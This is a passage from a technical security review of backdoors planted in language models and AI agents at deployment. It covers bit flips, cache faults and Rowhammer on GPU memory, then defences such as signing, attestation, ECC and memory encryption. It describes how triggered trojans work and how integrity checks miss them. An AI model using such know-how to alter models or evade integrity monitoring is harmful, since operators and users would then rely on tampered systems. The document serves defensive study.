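The attacker may not need to do the calculations. According to *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), Takehi and colleagues showed that advanced language models can edit another model's weights from a written instruction, and Penha used Google's Gemini to make a small Qwen model give a chosen reply to a question about the weather. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) tests this approach with triggers. The editing model receives the weights and a description of the desired behaviour, but it gets no examples of the task and cannot run the model it is changing.

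### Bit flips in chat models and agents

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present Flip-Agent, the closest attack to TrojBits shown in newer models, in *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents*. It targets language models that carry out a task in several steps and use external tools. The team tested it on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters in simulated online shopping. After the bit flips, a request containing a word such as "sneakers" led the agent to recommend the attacker's chosen brand 92.6% to 99.2% of the time. TBT, which worked well on image classifiers, reached at most 55.6% on the same task.

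The trigger here is an everyday word that the customer types. The attacker cannot edit the request but doesn't need to, because enough people shop for sneakers. This makes the attack easier to use than one that needs a strange word in the prompt, but it also gives an operator more chances to notice a pattern in the answers. A second version changes only which shopping platform the agent uses along the way, not the final recommendation, so an operator who reviews only final answers would miss it.

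The success rates are probably somewhat inflated. An unaltered agent will sometimes recommend the chosen brand anyway, but the main comparison does not include such an agent. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can flip exactly the selected bits.

The attack in *TFL*, mentioned in the first section, alters a model's weights but uses no trigger. Its researchers flipped between 3 and 14 bits in three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The models then gave false answers when asked who the first US president was and which mountain is the highest. One model named William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, as the first.

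Some researchers would count these questions as triggers. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes syntactic triggers, such as inserted words, from semantic ones, where any input about a chosen topic sets off the behaviour. But here a trigger means something the attacker adds to an input. TFL adds nothing, and everyone who asks the question gets the false answer, so it is better described as corrupting a fact. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) describes a related attack that shifts a model's stance on particular topics.

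*TFL* describes the side effects as minor, but its figures leave room for doubt. Its main comparison gives no scores for the unaltered models. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B answered 36% to 37% of questions correctly after the *TFL* attack. The same model scored 61% to 67% after a different bit-flip attack that changed 50 bits. The test conditions may not have been identical, but a gap this large suggests that the *TFL* attack damaged much more than two facts.

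### A fault in the model's working memory

*CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) alters a language model's key-value cache and leaves the text and weights unchanged. This temporary store holds two lists of numbers, called keys and values, that the model calculates for each token, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new word. Flipping one bit of a value that belongs to the prompt's last token was enough to force a chosen answer.

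The researchers tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and on sorting questions by type. The attack succeeded between 97.07% and 100% of the time for every combination of model, dataset and target answer. The attacker needs to know only the model's architecture, because locations found in a public model also worked in versions the researchers fine-tuned for other tasks.

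Al Nahian and colleagues call the bit flip a trigger and the attack a trojan, but the attack does not meet the definition used here because the model contains no hidden behaviour. The attacker has to cause a new fault for each answer, at the right moment. Without the fault, the model works exactly as its developer intended, so the claim that the attack preserves clean accuracy is true but trivial.

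Because this attack changes the cache and not the weights, comparing the weights with a trusted copy will find no difference at any point, and reloading them repairs nothing. The evidence disappears when the server clears the cache. A defence has to protect the cache as well as the weights, or recalculate important answers from scratch on another machine without the fault. One flipped bit can also affect more than one user, because some servers reuse the cached part of a prompt when several requests begin with the same text. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) studies faults that reach every request sharing that part.

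### Physical faults

None of these studies clearly demonstrates a trigger-activated trojan that physical faults created in the weights of a current large language model.

| Study | Trigger in the text | Change to the weights | How the researchers made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TrojBits* | Rare words | 90 to 504 bits | No physical flips reported |
| *BadEdit* | Rare word | Three matrices | Software, as a real attacker would |
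| Wang and colleagues | Everyday word | Selected bits | Success rates assume exact flips |
| *TFL* | None added | 3 to 14 bits | Memory tested separately from the reported scores |
| *CacheTrap* | None | None | Mostly simulated, with one disputed physical test |

The TFL team set up a Rowhammer test and found about 5.5 million flippable bits. If these are spread evenly, each position in a page has roughly 80 cells that flip in the required direction, so it should be easy to find a suitable cell for each of a few flips. But the team reports no answers from a model altered this way. The DDR3 test machine had 8 gigabytes of memory, and even the smallest of the three models needs about 16 gigabytes in its 16-bit version.

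CacheTrap's physical test is harder to judge. Al Nahian and colleagues report that they flipped the required bit in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor and controlled the answers of Llama-3.1-8B every time. They describe the target as the highest exponent bit and number it 15, but in the 16-bit format they used, bit 15 is the sign. The one reproducible flip they document in detail appears to fall on a mantissa bit, which would change the value far less than flipping the highest exponent bit. These may be errors in the description, but the result needs independent confirmation, and even if it holds, it concerns the cache rather than the weights.

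Other researchers have reported that bit flips in a language model's weights can weaken its safety training, but those changes affect every request and need no trigger. A full demonstration of a trojan would have to combine a trigger like Flip-Agent's with real hardware faults, then measure the model with all the unwanted flips included. OneFlip's results were near-perfect in software, but it performed much worse when Roy and colleagues included those flips in their tests.

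## What does a signed or hashed model file guarantee?

A defender with a trusted copy of the weights can detect any change to a model file by comparing the two bit by bit, but this is cumbersome when the files are many gigabytes, especially if they are on different machines. A cryptographic hash function makes the comparison easier by turning a file of any size into a fixed-length fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The developer records the hash once, and anyone who later receives the file can recalculate it and check whether it matches.

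Even the smallest change to a file produces a completely different hash. Computers store the letters b and c as 01100010 and 01100011, which differ only in the last bit. The SHA-256 hash of b begins 3e23e816, while the hash of c begins 2e7d2c03, and the remaining characters are just as different. Every bit of the hash depends on every bit of the file, and flipping a single bit, even in a 100-gigabyte model, changes about half of the hash's 256 bits.

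Two different files can have the same hash, because there are more possible files than hashes. The chance that an altered file happens to keep its SHA-256 hash is about 1 in 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a file. A simple sum of all the weights would be a much weaker check, because an attacker who raised one weight by 128 steps could keep the sum the same by lowering another by 128.

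### Where to keep the hash

Suppose a server stores a model and its hash in the same folder, and a program checks the model against the hash before loading it. An attacker with write access to the folder can change some weights and replace the stored hash with that of the altered file. The check will then pass. It can still catch accidental damage, but it doesn't protect against this attacker.

The defender therefore has to keep the hash somewhere the attacker can't change it. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies, recommends hashing each release of a model and keeping the hashes in a secure vault or a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing secrets. This works well within one organisation, but a company that publishes a model to thousands of strangers needs a way for all of them to recognise the correct hash,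 which a digital signature provides.

The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker who lacks the private key can still overwrite the model, the hash and the signature, but cannot produce a signature on the new hash that passes this check.

However, an attacker can sign the altered model with a different key, so the user has to know which public key belongs to the publisher. If the user takes the key from the same folder as the model, an attacker who can replace the model there can also replace the key, just as they could replace a hash.

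### A model in several files

Large models usually consist of many files. Take a small example with three weight files, W₁, W₂ and W₃, and one settings file, C. The publisher could sign each file separately, but an attacker could then combine files from two genuine versions, all with valid signatures. A hash tree lets the publisher sign everything at once. With H as the hash function and ‖ for joining two hashes end to end, the publisher calculates

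h₁ = H(W₁), h₂ = H(W₂), h₃ = H(W₃), h₄ = H(C),

a = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), b = H(h₃ ‖ h₄),

root = H(a ‖ b),

and signs only the root. If one bit of W₂ changes, h₂ changes, and so do a and the root, so the signature no longer fits.

The tree also lets a machine check one file without reading the others. A machine that needs only W₂ calculates h₂, combines it with h₁ to get a, combines a with b to get the root, and checks the signature on the root. It needs only two hashes from the publisher, h₁ and b. The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the size of the model, reaching ten for 1,024 pieces.

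The main standard for signing models uses a simpler arrangement, in which one signature covers a list of every file's hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed with companies including Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. The list can include settings, datasets and the tokeniser as well as the weights. It is stored in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model.

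To verify a model, the software first checks the signature on the list of file hashes, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, by hsiangjenli, also describes comparing a single overall hash. If an attacker replaces part of the stored model, as Qi and colleagues did, at least one file hash will differ.

The standard lets a publisher sign with its existing certificates, a plain key pair or Sigstore, a service that signs without long-lived keys. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account, and the service issues a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that account. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where the publisher can look for signatures that someone else has made in its name. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user verifies the model against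 a claimed identity. The user therefore still has to know which account the real publisher uses.

### Who signs models, and who checks?

NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in NGC, its online model catalogue, since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. An earlier NVIDIA security document described signing every model as an eventual goal. *Model Signature Verification*, NVIDIA's instructions for users, states that the company now signs all the models it publishes there.

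Checking a model's signature is less automatic than signing it. NVIDIA's serving software automatically compares the files it downloads with checksums, but users have to verify the signature separately. The instructions tell them to download the model into a new folder and verify that copy. If the service keeps using files it downloaded earlier, nobody has checked the signature on the weights it runs.

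Users also download the certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue servers. Someone who controlled those servers might be able to replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. An operator can make this harder by keeping a certificate from an earlier download and investigating any unexpected change.

Google's model-sharing site Kaggle may have adopted the standard too, but reports differ. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the standard as already integrated into Kaggle, whereas HiddenLayer, whose staff helped lead the project, writes that Kaggle and NGC are "actively adopting" it. Neither account shows how many users verify the models they download, which matters more for security than how many models are signed.

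Government guidance goes further than common practice, but it is only advice. The NSA's 2024 document recommends storing hashes separately, checking models before and during use, and preparing to return quickly to the last good version. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends signing training data too, using signatures that should withstand quantum computers. It also recommends that each person who revises the data sign their revision.

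New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published the most recent of these documents, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), with agencies from seven other countries. The document recommends hashes and signatures for models as well as data, and a registry of the versions an organisation has tested and approved, but leaves each organisation to decide which measures to prioritise. In industry, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also promotes signed records covering a model's development.

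A registry of current versions can reveal that an attacker has restored an old model file, which a signature check alone would miss. If a publisher finds a backdoor in version 1 and releases version 2, the signature on version 1 normally remains valid. An attacker who can write to the server's storage could put version 1 back, and it would pass the signature check. A registry that lists only version 2 would expose the switch, provided the attacker cannot edit the registry.

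### What happened before the signature

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files, not that the weights are safe. Neither a signature nor a comparison with a trusted copy can reveal a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer saved them. NCSC-NZ warns that hashes and signatures only confirm that a file matches its source and do not cover changes made before publication.

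The signer may not be the developer. NVIDIA's catalogue includes Meta's Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, after any optimisation and packaging. The signature on that model shows that NVIDIA published the files, but not that they contain the weights Meta trained. A user who wants that assurance needs a signature or hash from Meta and a record of any changes NVIDIA made.

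Signing the training data helps, because an investigator can then find out who added or altered an example. But a signed example can still be poisoned, and a dishonest employee can sign one. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending AI systems against sabotage, therefore combines secure infrastructure and programmes against insider threats with audits of the training data.

### Attestation

A customer who sends data to someone else's server cannot inspect the files on it. Attestation gives the customer a statement, signed by the server's hardware, about what the server has loaded. The process usually works like this:

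1. As the machine or a protected program starts, trusted hardware or firmware hashes each component before it runs. Many systems add the results to a protected register R, using R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component)). Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a value of its choice.
2. The customer sends the server a new random number.
3. The hardware signs the register's value together with that number, using a private key that should never leave the chip. The number prevents the server from sending an old statement again.
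4. The customer checks the signature with the help of the chip maker's certificates and compares the register's value with the one the approved software should produce.
5. If both checks succeed, the customer sends the data, or a key that decrypts it.

The protected program often runs in a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Intel and AMD offer versions that protect a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA offers one for graphics processors.

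These measurements usually cover firmware, the operating system and sometimes the program that serves the model, but not the weights, which are loaded later as ordinary data from a disk or network. The attestation can therefore be correct even when the approved program has loaded altered weights. The developer can prevent this by writing the expected hash of the weights into the program and having it reject any weights that don't match. The measurement of the program then also covers that hash. Alternatively, the program can hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the register.

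*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) described a weakness in two earlier designs that used trusted hardware for neural networks. Both protected the calculation, but an attacker could change the weights in ordinary memory before the protected part used them.

### DeepAttest

Chen and Fu, who later also led the work on ProFlip, designed DeepAttest for device makers who want to control which models run on their hardware. The device refuses to run a model unless its weights contain a secret mark. To add the mark, the maker trains the model a little further with the loss

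L = L₀ + γ · MSE(f, Xw).

L₀ is the ordinary training loss, w is a list of averaged weights from one layer, X is a secret random matrix and f is the device's fingerprint. MSE is the mean squared error, so the second term is small when the weights multiplied by X are close to the fingerprint. γ controls how strongly training enforces the mark. In tests on four networks, the marked models were about as accurate as the originals.

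The device keeps the secret values in a trusted execution environment. When a model starts, the trusted program copies the marked layer into protected memory, reads the mark and stops the model if even one bit is wrong. It repeats the check at intervals, or when the operating system reports that the model's memory has changed. Checking once per 100 images increased processing time by an average of 7.2% on an Intel processor and 4.4% on a simulated graphics processor.

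Chen and colleagues included deliberate memory changes in their threat model, but the protection they calculated is for large changes. They marked at least 10% of each model, so an attacker who alters more than 4% of the memory holding the weights has at most a 10% chance of escaping detection. For their 276.7-megabyte VGG-16 network, 4% is about 11 megabytes, whereas OneFlip changes one bit.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker overwrites blocks at random. An attacker planting a trojan chooses particular weights, and the check does not read any outside the marked layer. A small change inside the layer might also go undetected, because the mark depends on averages of many weights, rounded to zeros and ones. Fairly small amounts of random noise did break the mark in tests, but the tests did not include carefully chosen bit flips. A hash of the same layer would detect any change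 to it. DeepAttest therefore works better as a licence check than as a defence against deployment-stage trojans.

*AttestLLM* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models on personal devices. Its trusted hardware looks for a watermark in a few randomly chosen layers at a time. If a model has 32 layers and the hardware checks four per round, a single altered layer has an 87.5% chance (28/32) of being missed in one round. The chance of missing it in all of 20 independent rounds is about 7%. Even when the hardware selects the altered layer, it detects the alteration only if the watermark check reveals it.

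### Stolen attestation keys

Attestation fails if an attacker obtains the private key that signs the statements. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from Intel and AMD systems. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker needs physical access to the server and places a device between the processor and its memory. Some of the keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status, according to The Hacker News (2025). Two related attacks disclosed weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted systems with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail also works on the newer DDR5.

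An attacker with a stolen key can sign a statement that lists the approved software while the machine runs something else. Researchers have shown that this also undermines NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors, because an AI model can run outside the protected environment and still pass the check. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations.

An attacker who can only run a program on the same server cannot use these attacks. The attacks matter when the customer does not trust the company that owns the hardware, which is the situation in which many customers want attestation. If the customer accepts an attestation from any genuine chip, the attacker may not need physical access to the customer's server, because a key from a machine the attacker owns could be enough. A customer who accepts only known machines in a physically secure data centre is better protected.

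### Between the check and the use

Even if the signer is honest and the attestation key is uncompromised, both checks cover the weights only at a particular moment, so they can miss later changes. In a hypothetical example, a service verifies a model file, includes the file's hash in the attestation and then runs for several days.

| Time | Event | Weights in the file | Weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
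| Monday, 09:00 | The operator verifies the signature | Correct | Not loaded |
| Monday, 09:10 | The service hashes the weights and loads them | Correct | Correct |
| Monday, 14:00 | An attacker flips one bit in memory | Correct | Altered |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | A customer requests attestation, which succeeds | Correct | Altered |
| Thursday, 11:00 | The operator verifies the file again, successfully | Correct | Altered |
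| Friday, 03:00 | The service restarts and reloads the file | Correct | Correct |

Two checks miss the trojan during the 85 hours it is active. Wednesday's attestation has a new signature but contains the measurement from Monday at 09:10, because the hardware signs the value in the register without hashing the weights again. Thursday's check reads the file, which the attacker never changed.

There is also an earlier gap of ten minutes between verification and loading. If an attacker with write access to the file alters it at 09:05, the service will load the altered weights even though the signature check succeeded. In this example, the hash at 09:10 would differ from the expected one, and a customer who requested attestation would notice. A service that relies only on the 09:00 check would miss the change. To close this gap, the program should copy the weights into memory that other programs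 cannot write to, hash that copy, and use the same copy for the model. If it hashes the file and then reopens it to load the weights, an attacker can still change the file in between.

The operator could restart the service more often, but loading and checking a large model takes time. NVIDIA lists a version of Llama 3.1 at 131 gigabytes, which would take more than a minute to hash at 2 gigabytes per second. Restarting every night would cut the trojan's active time in the example from 85 hours to 13, unless the attacker repeated the attack. To detect Monday afternoon's flip, the operator would have to check the weights in memory after loading. Preventing it would require protecting the memory itself.

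## Can memory protection stop the weights from being changed?

Memory protection can make it much harder to change weights with Rowhammer, but the protections in most current machines do not make it impossible. Memory chips refresh rows at risk of bit flips, and error-correcting memory repairs small errors. Researchers have defeated both, most recently on graphics processors in August 2026. An operator can also keep the weights away from weak memory cells and from other people's programs, or encrypt the memory.

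### Refreshing the rows next to busy ones

Refreshing all the memory more often could stop Rowhammer, which drains a row's charge before the next refresh, but it would take far too much time. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) puts the theoretical maximum at about 500,000 row openings per refresh period on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that cells on the same type of card flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row. To prevent that many openings between refreshes, the card would have to refresh its memory more than 40 times as often.

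Bits also tend to flip more easily in newer memory. The GPUHammer paper cites tests in which flipping a bit took 139,000 row openings in DDR3, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, the low-power memory used in phones.

Since DDR4, memory chips have therefore used Target Row Refresh (TRR), which tracks the rows that programs open most often and gives only their neighbours an extra refresh. But the tracker has room for only a few rows. An attacker can fill it by opening many harmless rows, called decoys, so that the chip fails to track the rows that are doing the damage.

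Newer standards add refresh management (RFM), in which the memory controller counts row openings in each bank, a block of rows that share circuitry. After a set number of openings, the controller pauses so the chip can perform extra refreshes. The chip still has to identify which rows need them.

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) removes this guesswork by giving every row its own counter. When a counter reaches its limit, the controller is signalled to wait while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows. Decoys no longer help the attacker, because opening one row does not erase another row's count. But the manufacturer has to set the limit low enough that two neighbours together cannot flip a cell. If a cell flips after its two neighbouring rows have been opened 12,300 times in total, each neighbour must trigger a refresh before it reaches 6,150.

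Few machines have these newer protections. In 2025, the GPUHammer paper reported no known commercial system that used either. The GPUThor paper mentions RFM in some chips with GDDR6X, a type of graphics memory. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the DDR5 and GDDR6 standards include RFM, but processors' DDR5 memory controllers have yet to implement it. Operators cannot add per-row counters to existing chips, so that protection requires new hardware.

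### How error correction can produce a wrong value

Error-correcting memory (ECC) is designed to repair bits after they flip, rather than to prevent flips. The usual scheme corrects one wrong bit in a small block and detects two. A code with four data bits shows how this works, and how it fails when three bits flip.

The memory stores the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word. It fills positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

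- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The bit in position 8 is set so that the whole word has an even number of 1s. The data 1011 becomes the word 01100110. If one of the first seven bits flips, the numbers of the failed checks add up to its position, and the total number of 1s becomes odd. If two bits flip, the total stays even but at least one check fails, so the memory detects an error that it cannot repair.

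| Positions that flip | Word the memory reads | Failed checks | Number of 1s | Memory's response | Data the program receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Even | None | 1011 |
| 6 | 01100010 | 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 6 back | 1011 |
| 3 and 6 | 01000010 | 1 and 4 | Even | Reports an error | None |
| 2, 3 and 6 | 00000010 | 1, 2 and 4 | Odd | Flips position 7 | 0000 |

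With three flips, the checks give the same result as a single flip in position 7. The memory "corrects" that bit, which was right, so 1011 becomes 0000. All the checks now pass, and the program receives the wrong number without warning. This error, called a miscorrection, can happen because two valid words in this code may differ in only four positions, so three flips can leave a word one flip away from the wrong valid word. Codes for longer blocks detect some triple flips, but not all.

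### Five attacks on graphics memory

A series of attacks on NVIDIA graphics cards has tested these protections. GPUHammer was the first to flip bits in the memory of a discrete graphics processor. It found eight flippable bits across four banks of an A6000 with ECC switched off. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a single 16-bit weight lowered the accuracy of five image networks by 56% to 80%.

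Three more attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, followed in April 2026. They flipped bits in the graphics processor's page tables, which gave the attacker's program access to memory that belonged to others. The attacker could then take over the host computer. GPUBreach succeeded even with an active IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach.

GPUThor followed in August. It directs more of its accesses at the rows that do the damage while still evading TRR, which greatly increases the number of flips. Lin and colleagues compared the five attacks:

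| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, ECC off | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Loss of model accuracy |
| GeForge (April 2026) | 18 | System takeover with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (April 2026) | 45 | System takeover, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | 758 | System takeover with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (August 2026) | 114,488 | Crashes and system takeover, even with ECC on |

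According to the GPUThor paper, ECC stopped all four earlier attacks because they caused so few flips that two rarely fell close together. GPUThor causes enough flips for several to land in the same block. Sims, however, wrote of GDDRHammer that ECC could slow such attacks but not stop them.

To estimate how often this happens, the researchers tested four banks on each of four cards with ECC off and counted the flips that fell within the same 16 bytes:

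| Card | Bit flips per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The totals of 387 double flips and two triple flips are predictions of what would get past ECC, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) presents them as results with ECC on. The researchers could enable ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other cards from a cloud provider that did not offer the option. In four banks of that card, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it silently miscorrected.

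NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code (ECC). From the errors they saw, Lin and colleagues infer that the code uses one byte of check bits for each 16 bytes of data and detects every double flip. These two inferences cannot both be exactly right. Eight check bits provide at most 255 different error signals, but correcting every single flip among the 136 stored bits, without mistaking a double flip for a single one, requires at least 271. Either the code works differently, or it miscorrects some double flips.

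Lin and colleagues found no flips in seven other cards or groups of cards, including the A30 with HBM2 memory, the RTX 4090 with GDDR6X and several newer cards with GDDR6. They tested only one gigabyte of memory on each, and suggest that these cards may have better protection or that an attack would need different access patterns. Memory type alone does not show whether a card is vulnerable, because the A10 also uses GDDR6 and had no flips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* describes cards with the newer GDDR7 as apparently safe from the April attacks, but the GPUThor paper lists no test of a GDDR7 card.

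### What this means for trojans

None of these experiments is known to have planted a trojan with a trigger. GPUHammer reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. The GPUThor paper describes the April attacks as system takeovers, and its own experiments show takeovers and crashes.

ECC still makes it considerably harder to plant a trojan by flipping bits in the weights. It repairs single flips, and when it detects a double flip on the A6000, every program stops until someone resets the card. The operator then reloads the model, which restores the weights. Only a miscorrection could leave altered weights in use, and it changes up to four bits in the same small block. A trojan planned around one exact bit, like OneFlip, would need a miscorrection whose changes happened to suit it.

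Such an opportunity may take a long time to find. The A6000 has about 384 banks, and testing one bank with ECC on took roughly a day for each pattern of test data. At that rate, testing the whole card with one pattern would take more than a year. One silent miscorrection in four banks is too little evidence to estimate how common they are.

The takeover is a greater danger, because an attacker who controls the host can write the weights needed for a trojan without having to find suitable memory cells. When ECC detects an error, the driver takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop the programs on the card, which can use the damaged data in the meantime. If the damage is in a page table, this is long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU is off. The researchers also used the silent miscorrection to take over a host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

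### NVIDIA's advice

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA urged customers to switch on system-level ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). Some Hopper and Blackwell cards also have ECC built into the memory chips, which is on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. System-level ECC uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow a card by up to 10%, so some cloud providers leave it off.

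NVIDIA issued a new notice in August 2026, shortly before the GPUThor paper appeared. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computers for research, summarised its recommendations:

- Switch on system-level ECC wherever the card supports it.
- Switch on the IOMMU and check that it is working.
- Use data-centre cards where security matters most.
- Watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and rows that the card has replaced with spares.
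- Review who shares each card and how well their work is separated.

OSG warns that ECC is not a complete solution and that a driver update cannot fully fix the problem. It also cites NVIDIA's statement that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. This holds for the attack that uses detected errors, but the attack that uses a silent miscorrection worked with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU also protects only the host's main memory, not weights in the card's own memory.

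Monitoring helps because an attacker is likely to cause many corrected errors before finding one that serves the attack. On the A6000, detected but uncorrectable errors crashed the card about once an hour, which any operator would notice. But Lin and colleagues also describe a slower search, lasting about four days, that avoids these crashes. They found that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, so an operator should respond early when the count rises.

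The researchers plan to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web. Publication would make the attack much easier to copy, so operators who rely on ECC alone have until then to add other protections.

### Keeping weights off weak pages

Most memory cells do not flip even under attack, so an operator could map the weak ones and store the weights elsewhere. Roy and colleagues proposed this defence against their own attack, ROBBIN. The operating system would place the model only on pages where testing found no flippable cells.

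They tried it with ResNet-20 on the Micron module. The attack success rate fell from 95% to 62% for the 8-bit network and from 90% to 49% for the 32-bit one, which are the rates the trigger reaches alone. Clean accuracy returned to 91% for both.

The amount of memory that can't be used for weights depends on how many of a module's pages are fault-prone. If the tested pages are typical, an 8-gigabyte module would lose about 0.6 gigabytes in the best case (7.1% of pages) and 4.9 in the worst (60.9%). The operator can still use those pages for other data, and a small network like ResNet-20 needs only about a megabyte. But a 5-gigabyte model would no longer fit on the worst module.

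Excluding only the weakest pages would leave more memory usable. ROBBIN needed just 18 to 130 pages, and Roy and colleagues suggest avoiding the pages with the most flippable bits. An attacker could adapt by using more of the remaining weak pages, but Roy and colleagues have not tested this.

The method also depends on a complete map of the flippable cells, which is hard to get because a stronger attack flips cells that a weaker test misses. GPUThor reports finding 22 flippable bits in four banks of an A6000 with GPUHammer's method and 57,247 with its own. An operator who had mapped the card with the older method would have considered nearly all of those cells safe. The page tables need the same protection as the weights, since a flip there can redirect the model to other data.

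### Separating tenants

A Rowhammer attacker needs to run a program on the same machine as the model, so the most dependable protection is a dedicated machine for the model. On a shared machine, keeping the weights in a separate graphics card's memory protects them from Rowhammer by programs on other cards. An integrated graphics processor doesn't provide this protection because it shares main memory with the machine's other programs.

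Some cloud services let customers take turns on one graphics card while their data stay in its memory, which is the arrangement GPUHammer assumed. The Next Web reports that the GPUThor team advises against sharing a card between customers who do not trust each other. Reserving a card for one customer makes computing more expensive, because the card may stand idle for much of the day.

Software can also separate customers within one memory, for instance by leaving unused rows between their data. This requires knowing which rows are physically adjacent, and row numbers are a poor guide to that. GPUThor flipped bits in rows whose numbers were up to 15 away from those it was opening, so a single empty row chosen by number might not separate two customers.

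Reserving a machine for one organisation doesn't help if that organisation runs untrusted code on it. A downloaded software package or an AI agent's program can attack memory just as another customer's program can. Untrusted code should therefore run on a different machine from the model.

### Encrypted memory

Several processors for confidential computing encrypt data before storing it in memory. A Rowhammer attacker can still flip bits in the encrypted data, but can no longer choose how the weights change.

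Encryption of this kind usually works on blocks of 16 bytes, enough for four 32-bit weights. If one encrypted bit flips, the whole block decrypts to what looks like random data. An attacker who wanted to turn 0.75 into 1.5 instead gets four unpredictable numbers. Each has a 44% chance of exceeding 100,000 in magnitude, because its exponent is effectively random. In about nine cases out of ten, at least one of the four is that large, and the network will probably malfunction visibly.

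The damage is less obvious with 8-bit weights. The block then holds sixteen of them, and none can fall outside −128 to 127. A large network might work almost normally with sixteen random weights. The attacker could flip different bits and send inputs to see what each flip does, but cannot calculate the effect in advance.

This protection depends on the type of encryption. Some methods combine each data bit p with a secret key bit k and store the result, c = p ⊕ k, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ. Decryption calculates p = c ⊕ k. If c flips, so does p, and no other bit changes. Rowhammer would work on such memory as it does on unencrypted memory.

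Encryption alone does not detect changes to memory. To detect them, the processor must calculate a short code from each block's data and a secret key, and store it with the block. When it reads the block, it recalculates the code and stops if the two codes differ. An attacker without the key can get a damaged block accepted only by chance, about once in 268 million attempts with a 28-bit code. The attacker can still crash the service by causing errors, but the model does not use the damaged weights.

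Confidential-computing systems differ in whether they check that data read from memory is unaltered. Intel's original SGX verified the contents of its protected memory, but the later server version dropped this check to support much larger memories. Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, can optionally verify memory with a 28-bit code. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts memory and stops other software from overwriting it, but does not verify each block with a keyed code. NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its own memory, even in confidential mode. An operator worried about Rowhammer should ask whether a system verifies what it reads from memory, because encrypted memory is not always verified.

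### Writes that the machine permits

These protections all deal with changes that bypass normal memory writes. If malicious code inside the serving program overwrites a weight, as in the attack by Costales and colleagues, the hardware handles it like any other write. It calculates check bits that match the altered weight, encrypts the weight with the right key and stores a valid code. The same happens when the write comes from an administrator, or from an attacker who has taken over the system through the page tables. To find such a change, the defender has to compare the weights in use with a trusted copy.

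## Can the weights be checked while the model is running?

A defender can check a running model by recalculating a hash or checksum of the weights in memory and comparing it with a reference value from a trusted copy. This would catch faults introduced after loading, which file signatures and load-time hashes miss. Because the check must be repeated while the model is in use, researchers have looked for ways to read fewer weights or store shorter reference values, but each approach leaves some changes undetected. The best-known schemes were designed around attacks that ruin accuracy, and a trojan may alter different weights and bits.

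### Checksums with a secret grouping

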